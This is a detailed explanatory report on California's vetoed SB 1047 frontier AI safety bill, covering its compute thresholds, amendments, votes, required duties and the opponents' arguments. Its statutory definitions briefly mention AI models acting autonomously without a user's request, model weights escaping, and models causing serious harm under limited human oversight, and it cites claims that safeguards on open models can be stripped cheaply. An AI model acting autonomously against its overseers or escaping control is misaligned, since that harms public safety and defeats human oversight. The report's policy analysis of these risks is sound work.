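# California's SB 1047: the vetoed frontier AI safety bill and the politics of binding rules

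## Background: the bill, the actors and the vote

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have put enforceable safety duties on the companies that train the largest AI models. It would have required them to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to switch their models off, and hold back any model that carried an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Scott Wiener, a Democrat who represented San Francisco in the State Senate, introduced the bill in February. Both houses of the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September.

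In California, a bill's "sponsor" is an outside group that proposes it and works to pass it. SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI; Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy; and Encode Justice, a youth-led group. Trade associations such as the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and Meta and several members of Congress soon joined them. The Los Angeles Times counted it among roughly 50 AI bills before the legislature that year (*This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears*, 2024).

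### Frontier models and the compute threshold

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and usually one of the most expensive to train. *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes frontier models more simply as "the largest and most powerful" AI systems. SB 1047 measured a model's size, which is different from its power.

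A developer trains a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, using a vast body of data. The model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies, and SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The bill also placed duties on the operators of large computing clusters, meaning linked machines with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations at its maximum speed, and longer in practice because real clusters run well below their maximum.

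SB 1047 used the amount of computation in training to help decide which models it covered, mainly because its duties began before training, when there was no model to test. A developer knows beforehand how much compute it will use, because it has to build or rent the machines. Compute also roughly tracks capability, since developers had got better models in large part by training with more of it. And because so much compute is expensive, the duties fell only on a few rich companies, which mattered to Senator Scott Wiener, whose district had many startups.

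Compute is known to be an imperfect measure of capability because better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less of it. A fixed threshold therefore covers fewer and fewer of the models that lawmakers had in mind. To address this, the March version of the bill also covered any model likely to match, on common benchmarks, the performance of one above the threshold, as the Senate Judiciary Committee explained in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). In June, Wiener replaced that test with a cost requirement. The bill now covered only models that both exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute at market rates.

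The price test has the opposite effect, raising the effective threshold as hardware improves. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, a run of 10^26 costs $100 million. If the price halves, the same run costs $50 million and is no longer covered, and a developer has to reach 2 × 10^26 before any duty applies. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required a state agency to update the compute figure every year from 2027, but apart from an inflation adjustment, only the legislature could have changed the $100 million.

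### Why a state, and why a binding rule

Congress had passed no statute that set safety duties for frontier developers. An executive order signed by President Joe Biden in October 2023 required developers to report training runs above the same 10^26 operations, but later presidents can revoke such orders, and Donald Trump revoked this one in January 2025. Some AI developers argued in 2024 that any regulation should be federal. Wiener agreed that the country needed a federal solution, as MultiState reported in *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes*, but he continued with a state bill. California had an unusual claim to go first, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both in San Francisco and Google and Meta were nearby to the south.

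A binding rule is a duty backed by a penalty or a court order. By 2024 AI labs had made many voluntary commitments, which no statute penalized them for breaking. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would test their models for security before release. In May 2024, around a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks for their frontier models.

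Wiener presented SB 1047 as a "commonsense measure" to put such commitments into law, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) that the bill's risk assessments were "not onerous" because they broadly matched procedures that developers "already claim to implement".

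That argument could both help and hurt the case for the bill, because if the labs were already doing what it required, the law would burden them little but also change little. The committee's reply was in the open letter that began its analysis, in which current and former employees of AI companies wrote in June 2024 that the companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". On this view, a binding rule matters later, when keeping a promise means delaying a product while a competitor releases one. The same bill could therefore look trivial to a supporter thinking of current practice and alarming to a company thinking of that situation.

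### Nine votes and a veto

The legislature's action log, which FastDemocracy published in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), gives the following sequence.

| Date in 2024 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill | |
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee approves | 9–0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee approves | 11–0 |
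| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee approves | 5–0 |
| 21 May | Senate passes the bill | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee approves | 8–0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee approves | 9–1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee approves | 11–3 |
| 28 August | Assembly passes the bill | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate accepts the Assembly's changes | 30–9 |
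| 29 September | Newsom vetoes the bill | |

Some sources give other counts of the floor votes. On the evening of 28 August, Ghaffary (2024) reported an Assembly vote of 41–9, while *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gave 49–15. Assembly members may add or change votes later the same day, which probably explains the differences. The office's figure for the Senate's second vote, 29–9, is one vote short of the log.

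No committee member had voted against the bill until July. By the end of August, a quarter of the Assembly members who cast a vote were against it. Another fifteen did not vote, which has the same effect as a no because a bill needs 41 votes in the 80-seat Assembly whatever the turnout. Overriding the governor's veto would have taken two-thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill's 30 votes in the Senate would have been enough, but its 48 in the Assembly were six short. The legislature held no override vote.

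### What the amendments changed

Legislators amended SB 1047 ten times, five times in each house. The bill that reached Newsom was much milder than the one the first committees saw, though not in every respect.

Under the March version, a developer's obligations depended on whether it judged, before training, that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the planned model would have a hazardous capability, such as making it significantly easier to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon or $500 million of damage through cyberattacks. If it could, it had to certify this under penalty of perjury. If not, it had to put a full set of safeguards in place before training, and could not start at all while an unreasonable risk remained. The problem with this rule is that it asked developers to swear that they could reasonably rule out capabilities in a model nobody had built.

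Wiener's amendments of 5 June, which appear in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance", and specified that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty. They also narrowed the shutdown duty. Publishers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, had objected that they could not switch off copies on other people's machines. MultiState explained in *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* that the duty would no longer cover models that people had obtained under a licence available to anyone.

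Two weeks later the Assembly's privacy committee tightened the bill in some respects, so June's changes were not all concessions. The committee abolished the exemption that developers could get by giving the assurance, so the full duties now applied to every model above the threshold. It also dropped the sworn statement before training but kept a sworn annual certificate. It added compulsory outside audits from 2028 and let the Frontier Model Division, a state office the bill would have created, revise the compute threshold from 2027.

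The large concessions came on 15 August, in the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Anthropic had written on 23 July to Buffy Wicks, an Assembly member from Oakland, proposing among other things that the state hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused instead of enforcing the rules before any harm occurred. Wiener said the new text took the company's concerns into account. Calvin listed the changes for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. A comparison of the final bill with the 3 July version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), confirms the list, with some qualifications.

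The final bill dropped the Frontier Model Division and moved its main jobs of updating the threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors to the existing Government Operations Agency. A supervisory board, expanded from five members to nine, would oversee this work.

The July version also required a company's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. The final text dropped that penalty. It required the same officer to sign a "statement of compliance" for the attorney general, subject only to the ordinary law on filing false documents with a public agency.

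The bill's standard for developers changed from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". The original wording required a safety plan that gave grounds for confidence that the developer would not produce a dangerously risky model. The new wording concerned the developer's conduct rather than the result, and required the precautions that a reasonable person would have taken in its place. This is the ordinary standard of negligence law, and California's Civil Code already made people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. The change moved the bill closer to existing liability, but existing liability does not require anyone to write a plan, test a model or hire an auditor beforehand.

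The August amendments narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred but did not remove it. Under the July text, the attorney general could seek a fine for any violation from 2026 onwards, even if it caused no harm, but a court could order a shutdown or deletion only if a model had hurt someone, damaged or stolen property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The August text applied that condition to fines instead of court orders. A developer that skipped its safety plan without endangering anyone would not have been fined, but the attorney general could still have asked a court for an injunction. Calvin said the condition was missing for injunctions because California law already reserves them for wrongs that threaten irreparable injury.

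Some provisions became stricter over the same weeks. Compulsory audits would have started in 2026 instead of 2028, and developers would have had to publish their safety plans and audit reports, with redactions, rather than only send them to the state.

Christian Grose, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Los Angeles Times that some of the August amendments might make the bill more likely to pass, while Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, who opposed the bill, called them "more about optics than substance". The Senate approved the stricter May text with one vote against and the August text with nine against, so there is little sign that the softer wording won anyone over. Between the two votes the bill had become famous, and eight of California's members of Congress had written to Newsom on the day of the August amendments to urge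 a veto.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it judged AI systems by their size without regard to how risky their uses were, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024). A year later he signed SB 53, a weaker law by the same senator that relies mostly on disclosure. SB 1047 had won all nine of its recorded votes, and Newsom might have decided otherwise. The veto may therefore show only that this bill failed, and not that any rule strong enough to delay a training run or keep a finished model off the market will always be blocked before it becomes law.

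## What SB 1047 would have required of developers

The 26-page bill that legislators sent to Newsom applied to any "person" who trained a large enough model, which covered companies, nonprofits and individuals but not government bodies. Suppose that in early 2026 a company plans a training run that will use $200 million of computing at market prices. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, the run would use 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold.

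### Which models and which harms counted

Until 2027, the bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have estimated the cost themselves from the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, even if they owned their chips or had negotiated a discount. According to *SB 1047* (2024), an explainer from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, no model available in August 2024 reached that size. *Regulating the Future* (2024), by lawyers at Gibson Dunn, placed the leading public models just below the threshold and predicted that the next generation would cross it.

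If the Government Operations Agency had missed its 2027 deadline for updating the compute threshold, the figure of 10^26 operations would have stayed in force. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the agency could in practice only have raised the threshold. He was confident that 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million by 2027. A lower threshold would therefore have covered no new models, because smaller training runs would still have fallen below the bill's $100 million minimum.

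The bill also addressed fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on additional data. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, and the result may behave very differently from the original, so the bill set fine-tuning thresholds of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million.

| What someone does with a covered model | What the result is | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Copies it unchanged | Covered model derivative | Original developer |
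| Modifies it without fine-tuning, or combines it with other software | Covered model derivative | Original developer |
| Fine-tunes it for more than $10 million, with less than 3 × 10^25 operations | Covered model derivative | Original developer |
| Fine-tunes it for more than $10 million, with 3 × 10^25 operations or more | New covered model | Whoever fine-tuned it |
| Fine-tunes it for $10 million or less | Neither, on a literal reading | Original developer, on the usual reading |

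The last row seems to result from a drafting error. The bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so the status of copies fine-tuned for less was unclear. Mowshowitz read the bill as leaving the original developer responsible for all of these copies. A court might well have agreed, since the bill required courts to construe it liberally and the original developer to plan for what other people's fine-tuning might do.

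Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning had no duties as a developer, and Calvin noted that no agency could change that minimum. A person also became responsible only by doing the whole threshold amount of fine-tuning themselves. Otherwise, someone who downloaded an open-weight model could have inherited duties because of earlier fine-tuning they knew nothing about.

Nearly every duty in the bill referred to "critical harm", which covered four kinds of event:

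- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carries out the attack or gives "precise instructions" for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight, where its conduct results in death, great bodily injury or loss of property and would be a crime if a human did it, provided that the crime requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
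- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill did not say how many deaths or injuries counted as "mass casualties". The model had to have caused or "materially enabled" the harm. Mowshowitz took "materially enabled" to mean that the model contributed significantly and that things would have gone differently without its contribution.

The bill excluded three kinds of harm. The first was harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Calvin explained that, because of the words "ordinary person", harm would still count if a model pieced together a weapon recipe from obscure virology papers, even though an expert could in principle have done the same. The second was harm from a larger software system if the covered model had not materially contributed to the system's ability to cause it. The third was harm that the developer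 had not caused or materially enabled by creating, storing, using or releasing the model. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the August text, suggests that judges would often have settled this last point by considering whether the attacker could have done the same damage anyway.

### Before training

Most of the company's duties would have applied before it began training. It would have needed reasonable cybersecurity to prevent theft, misuse or unsafe modification of the model. These protections would have had to take account of skilled and well-funded attackers ("advanced persistent threats"), who could steal the whole model by copying its weights.

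The company would also have had to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. This meant stopping the training run, the model itself and every derivative, but only where the company controlled them. The bill did not give the state a way to shut models down directly. The company would have had to write down the conditions under which it would shut a model down, taking into account whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure, since a power company or hospital might depend on the model.

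Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that the June draft limited the shutdown duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer" but did not apply that limit to "a covered model", so a reader could think the duty reached published models too. The August amendments added the missing words. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Wiener told Representative Zoe Lofgren, a critic of the bill, that a developer had no duty to shut down a model that was no longer in its possession. If the imaginary company published its weights, it would have had to be able to stop only the copies on its own servers. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, regarded this as a generous exemption, because nobody can recall an open-weight model that turns out to be dangerous.

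The longest item on the list was the safety and security protocol, the written plan that the company had to adopt before training. The company chose its own methods, but the plan had to contain:

- protections and procedures that would amount to reasonable care against critical harm if the company carried them out;
- requirements specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed them;
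- a procedure for testing whether the model, or derivatives of it, posed an unreasonable risk;
- an account of how the tests dealt with later modifications, and with the possibility that someone might use the model to build another dangerous one;
- the conditions for a full shutdown;
- the procedure for changing the plan.

The requirement about later modifications was probably the hardest to meet, especially for open-weight developers. Brookings reported that a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If that is right, testing a model with its safeguards in place reveals little about what people could do with it a day after release. The plan did not have to name every test in advance. The July version had required developers to list specific tests before training, but Calvin said this was moved to the period before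 release because developers often work out which tests they need as they go.

The bill required the company to follow the plan as written, make senior staff responsible for it, publish a copy and send one to the attorney general. The company could redact only what was needed to protect public safety, trade secrets or information that other laws kept confidential, and the attorney general could demand the full version. After any material change, the company had to publish an updated copy within 30 days. It had to review the plan every year and keep the unredacted text for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. A catch-all clause also required the company to take reasonable care to adopt any "other appropriate measures" against critical harm.

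After that, the company could have begun training without a licence or anyone's approval. Wiener's letter contrasted this with the government licensing that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had recommended to the US Senate in 2023. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) made the same point about the June text, adding that the bill set no size limit on models. The state would have learned of the training run when it received the plan, but could not have made the company wait for a reply. Any delay would have come from writing the plan and putting the protections in place.

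### Before release or any other use

The company would have had to complete a new set of steps before using the model for anything besides training, reasonable evaluation or complying with the law. This requirement would have covered selling access and publishing the weights, but also internal use, such as having the model write code for the company's engineers.

SB 1047 would have required a developer to assess whether its model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer would have had to record the specific tests and their results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, though it would not have had to publish those records. It would also have had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace the model's actions and any resulting harm back to the model. The bill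 did not specify a method for tracing, which would have been difficult for copies running on other people's computers.

The bill's strictest rule could have kept a finished product off the market. It would have barred a developer from using or releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

The bill did not define "unreasonable risk". *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* calls it a common legal standard, meaning a risk that a reasonable person would not find reasonable. That definition allows for some risk but gives a company little help in deciding whether to release a model. The company would have made that judgment itself, and a court would have reviewed it only if the attorney general sued.

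For the related duty of reasonable care, the bill gave courts four things to consider, none of them conclusive:

- the quality of the company's plan;
- how faithfully the company followed it;
- how the plan and its execution compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously the company investigated and managed the risks.

The comparison with other developers could have mattered a great deal over time, because every developer would have had to publish its plan. A court could have compared the plans, and a company that fell well behind its competitors would have had trouble calling its own plan reasonable. But if all the leading companies had weak plans, the comparison would have helped each of them.

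The ban on release did not mention what the company knew or how careful it had been. Under a literal reading, a company that tested diligently and still missed a serious danger would have violated it. A judge used to negligence law might have considered the company's care anyway.

### After release

Within 30 days of first using or releasing the model, the company would have had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance, and another every year the model remained in use. The senior officer who signed each statement would have had to describe the critical harms the model might reasonably cause, assess the risk that the company's own plan would fail to prevent them, and explain how he or she had checked that the company was complying. An officer who had signed such a statement would have found it hard to claim later that he or she had never considered the danger.

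From 1 January 2026, the company would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year, give the auditor access to the unredacted documents, and publish the audit report with redactions. The auditor would have assessed whether the company had complied with the law and where its internal controls were weak. The auditor would not have had to decide whether the model was safe, though a good one would presumably have noticed if the tests were poor. The state's binding rules for auditors were not due until 1 January 2027, so the first year's auditors would have relied on whatever "best practices" existed for an almost new kind of audit.

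Finally, the company would have had 72 hours to report any AI safety incident to the attorney general, starting when it learned of the incident or learned enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. The bill defined an incident as an event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm and took one of four forms: a model acting on its own without a user's request; the theft, escape, accidental release or misuse of the model's weights, or unauthorized access to them; a critical failure of the controls on the model; or unauthorized use of the model to cause or materially enable critical harm.

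### Cloud providers, employees and the Board

If the imaginary company rented its machines, their operator would have had duties too. The bill covered anyone operating a computing cluster of the size described earlier, with network links of more than 100 gigabits per second. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator would have had to collect the customer's identity, business purpose, payment details and contact information, and assess whether the customer meant to train one. Banks run similar checks under "know your customer" rules. The operator would have had to repeat the check each time a customer came back for that much computing, and keep records for seven years.

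The operator also had to be able to shut down any machines that such a customer was using to train or operate models. This duty was broader in one respect than the developer's, because it applied to any model the customer controlled, whether or not the bill covered that model. An operator could therefore have cut off a large customer running a published open-weight model on rented machines, even though the model's original developer did not have to be able to shut down the customer's copy.

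SB 1047 would have protected employees who went to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner with reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the safety rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The second ground would have applied even if the company had broken no law and the model was not a covered one. "Employee" included corporate officers, contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. The company would also have had to run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who raised a concern, and report the disclosures every quarter to officers and directors not implicated in them. An employee who faced retaliation could have asked a court for a temporary order, and officials could have published a redacted version of the complaint.

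The nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the agency's thresholds, audit rules and guidance before they took effect. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly would have chosen two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee the other two members. No member could have had a financial interest in a company the Board regulated, which would have made the industry seat hard to fill. The thresholds and audit rules would have been binding, but developers would only have had to "consider" the safety guidance, along with federal guidance and industry best practice.

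One part of the bill, which imposed no duties on developers, would have set up a 14-member consortium to plan CalCompute, a publicly owned computing cluster, preferably within the University of California, intended to widen access to computing for research. This part would have taken effect only if the legislature funded it in a later budget.

### Enforcement and the cost of two violations

Gibson Dunn noted that only the attorney general could sue under the bill, although an employee could ask a court for a temporary order. Victims could still bring ordinary negligence claims. A company could not use its contracts to shift its liability under the bill to customers, and a court could disregard a corporate structure that a group of companies had set up to avoid liability.

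Lawyers disagreed about how far the bill reached outside California. Wiener wrote in his letter that the duties applied to any company doing business in the state, wherever it trained its models. Gibson Dunn argued that the bill contained no such language, and that courts generally presume a state's laws stop at its borders. The firm also saw a possible First Amendment challenge, because the bill required companies to write assessments and a federal appeals court had just ruled against similar requirements in two other California laws. The bill would not have applied where federal law preempted it or where its safety rules strictly conflicted with a developer's federal contract.

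The attorney general could mainly have sought civil penalties, damages and court orders. A whistleblower violation that also broke the state's Labor Code could have brought that code's penalty even if no one was hurt. Any other penalty against a developer would have required a violation that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. Contrary to Brookings's description, the attorney general could have sued before a critical harm had happened or was imminent. Court orders had no such condition, and the harm needed for a fine could have been much smaller than a critical harm. The Future of Life Institute gave the example of a judge ordering a company to fix a glaring vulnerability before any disaster. The August amendments deleted the explicit mention of shutdown and deletion orders, as Calvin noted, but courts could still have granted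 any relief they thought appropriate.

Cloud providers and auditors would have faced smaller penalties of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, capped at $10 million in total for related violations. These penalties would not have depended on harm, so a cloud provider could have been fined for failing to record a customer's details even if nobody was in danger.

If a developer's violation did harm or imminently threatened public safety, the maximum penalty would have been 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, at market prices, and 30 percent for any later violation. Suppose the imaginary company releases its model in late 2026 after skipping a test that its own plan requires. The test would have shown that the model can break into poorly defended networks, and a user gets it to destroy the records of a chain of clinics, at a cost of $30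 million. This is far below a critical harm, but it is harm to property. If the attorney general can show that skipping the test caused it, the penalty could be as much as 10 percent of the $200 million computing cost, or $20 million. The attorney general could also seek damages and ask a judge to halt sales until the company has run the test.

A year later, someone steals the model's weights. The company finds out on Monday morning and has until Thursday morning to report the theft, but says nothing. On Friday the thieves use the model to attack a water utility, which might have prepared if the state had passed on a warning. If a court finds that the company's silence created an imminent threat to public safety, this is a subsequent violation, with a maximum penalty of 30 percent of what the company spent on computing for the model, or $60 million. The two penalties together could come to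 40 percent, or $80 million.

The bill did not explain how to count violations, so it is unclear whether three skipped tests would have been one violation or three. That uncertainty might have made a cautious company slower to release a model. The penalty caps also did not depend on the size of the harm. If the attack had hit a power grid instead of the clinics and done $500 million of damage, the maximum penalty for a first violation would still have been $20 million, and anything more would have had to come from damages.

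## The opponents and their case

### Who opposed the bill, and when

Trade associations opposed SB 1047 months before it became widely known. On 8 May ten of them, including the Software and Information Industry Association, or SIIA (2024), wrote jointly to the Senate Appropriations Committee. The California Chamber of Commerce signed for the group, which included TechNet, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, and groups representing advertisers and land title companies. The committee approved the bill anyway. The associations kept writing all summer. A few days before the Assembly passed the bill, the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) urged members to vote no. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) announced that eight groups had asked Newsom for a veto in a joint letter on 28 August. One of the eight, the trade association NetChoice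 (2024), published the letter.

Startup investors joined the opposition in June. The startup accelerator Y Combinator issued a letter on 21 June, which more than 140 founders of AI startups had signed, according to Politico's *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). A few days later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, released an open letter warning that the bill would "stifle open-source AI", as Fortune (2024) reported. Wiener answered both firms on 1 July. Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, disputed his answer point by point in a 14-page letter of 2 August (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). Wiener also defended the bill at Y Combinator's headquarters, but its chief executive, Garry Tan, said afterwards that he had not changed his mind, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress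 Urge Veto of California AI Bill*.

Among the large developers, Meta wrote to Wiener in June. Google told lawmakers the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment" (The Markup, *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, 2024). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, did not set out the company's opposition until 21 August, six days after the last large round of amendments (OpenAI, 2024). Anthropic had asked for amendments and did not join the coalition.

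Several well-known researchers also opposed the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, opposed it in a Fortune op-ed on 6 August. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, argued over the summer that lawmakers should regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying technology. By mid-September, 228 people had signed an *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto the bill. Most were founders, investors or technology workers, but the first signatory listed was Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks. Yann LeCun signed as a professor at New York University, though he was also Meta's chief AI scientist.

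The last opponents to come forward were national politicians, who were Democrats like Wiener and Newsom. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). On 15 August she and seven other House Democrats from California, including Ro Khanna and Anna Eshoo, asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. A day later Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed" in a statement reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047*. She pointed to the work of a bipartisan House task force on AI led by two Californians, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Jay Obernolte. Politico suggested that she had a personal motive, since Wiener might one day run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat. Pelosi denied on KQED that elections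 had anything to do with it.

These opponents cited one another. Pelosi referred readers to Li and Lofgren, OpenAI cited Lofgren and Pelosi five days later, and the Chamber of Commerce then quoted Pelosi. The list of prominent opponents therefore represents fewer independent judgments than names.

### States should leave frontier models to Washington

Kwon's letter for OpenAI rested almost entirely on the claim that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Kwon argued that the harms in the bill, such as those from biological and nuclear weapons, are matters of national security, and that the experts on them work for the National Security Council, the Commerce Department, and the defense and intelligence agencies. A state office, Kwon argued, would compete for the same few experts and leave both governments weaker. Kwon added that decisions about publishing models bear on export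 controls and investment rules, which the federal government sets.

In a letter to the Speaker of the Assembly, Representatives Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) recalled defending California's privacy and clean-air laws against federal preemption. They thought this case was different, partly because only the federal government can negotiate AI rules with other countries.

Andreessen Horowitz added a constitutional version of the argument. Courts can strike down a state law that burdens interstate commerce far more than it benefits the state, and the firm thought the bill's benefits to California were close to zero. It also argued that the bill would not reach developers in other states, so companies could escape it by moving. The two claims are hard to reconcile, because a law that companies could escape by moving would put little burden on other states.

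Wiener replied that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks". In *Setting the Record Straight*, an open letter from Encode Justice, Gandhi told the eight House members that they could override any state rule they disliked by passing a federal one. The federal action that opponents cited could also be undone. The Chamber of Commerce pointed to draft guidance that the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published in July under President Biden's executive order. That same month, the Republican Party adopted a platform promising to repeal the order.

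### The law should regulate uses, not models

The eight groups that wrote to Newsom in late August thought the bill's basic mistake was that it "regulates model development instead of misuse". On this view a model is a general-purpose tool, and the law should deal with how people use it. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that federal law already punishes people who make biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. It also argued that American software companies had always researched and published with hardly any regulation until a product reached consumers. Even strict product liability, under which a manufacturer can owe damages without having been careless, applies only to businesses that sell or distribute the product. SB 1047's duties would have begun before training and covered models that nobody ever sold.

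Critics who took this view also objected to measuring models by size. The ten associations complained in May that the compute threshold was both too broad and too narrow, since a small malicious model could do more harm than a large one from a careful company. Lofgren and Eshoo proposed federal control of the physical tools needed to build weapons.

Wiener answered that the state should act before such harms occur. Gandhi told The Markup that the bill would only hold AI companies to the standards that "pretty much all other products" already meet. The two sides disagree about whether punishing the culprit afterwards is enough. It may be enough for fraud or a fake video, but it is a much weaker answer to a released pathogen, because the culprit may be dead or out of reach and no court can repair the damage.

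### Developers cannot foresee what others will do

Y Combinator wrote that responsibility should lie "with those who abuse these tools", according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*. In a letter of 8 August, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organizations that develop or promote open software and models, compared model developers to the maker of a word processor, who cannot promise that nobody will write a ransom note with it. The Chamber of Commerce compared the bill to a law that made the designer of any engine above a certain horsepower liable for every dangerous car that someone later built around it.

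Both comparisons make the bill sound stricter than it was. A ransom note is far less serious than a critical harm, and the final text required reasonable care, not a guarantee. The Chamber was also wrong to call the engine maker "automatically liable", because a penalty required a violation of the bill.

The Chamber had a better example, in which an outsider fine-tunes a published model on data about biological weapons that the original developer had deliberately left out. SB 1047 did require developers to plan for other people's modifications, and the Chamber asked whether releasing a model could ever count as reasonable if the developer could not rule this out. The bill did not define "unreasonable risk", so it gave companies little help in answering that question.

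In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), Senator Wiener replied that anyone injured by a model can already sue its developer for negligence, while only the attorney general could sue under SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz countered that existing liability is narrower than he implied, since most software comes with a contract, and California courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses that a contract covers. That is a fair point about business customers, but it has little bearing on deaths or on damage to the property of people who never signed a contract.

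### Companies would stop publishing model weights

The coalition was most united on open-weight models. In her letter of 7 August, Lofgren argued that small companies have access to advanced models because large companies publish them, and that the large companies would stop if they were held responsible for what strangers did with the models. Startups would then have to buy access from a few large firms. Meta, which had published its Llama models, made the same argument as a publisher. The AI Alliance, a group that includes Meta and IBM, argued that a company has little or no control over a model once someone has downloaded it, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*.

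Opponents also objected to particular duties. The ten trade associations thought that reporting safety incidents would oblige a publisher to monitor everyone who used its model. Andreessen Horowitz feared that the shutdown duty would put a hidden switch in models that hackers could find and use, like a backdoor in encryption. Lofgren thought no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could turn off. She also cited a July report from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, which had advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them yet.

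Supporters answered the shutdown objection by pointing out that the duty did not cover copies outside the developer's control. On misuse, Gandhi cited the rule that passed responsibility to anyone who fine-tuned a model heavily enough, but the original developer remained responsible for cheap modifications like the one in the Chamber's example. A later section examines how much this would have discouraged publication.

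Stoica made the boldest forecast, saying that if the bill passed, open models from abroad, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. He said three of the six best already came from China. Chinese companies took the lead in open-weight models even though the bill was vetoed.

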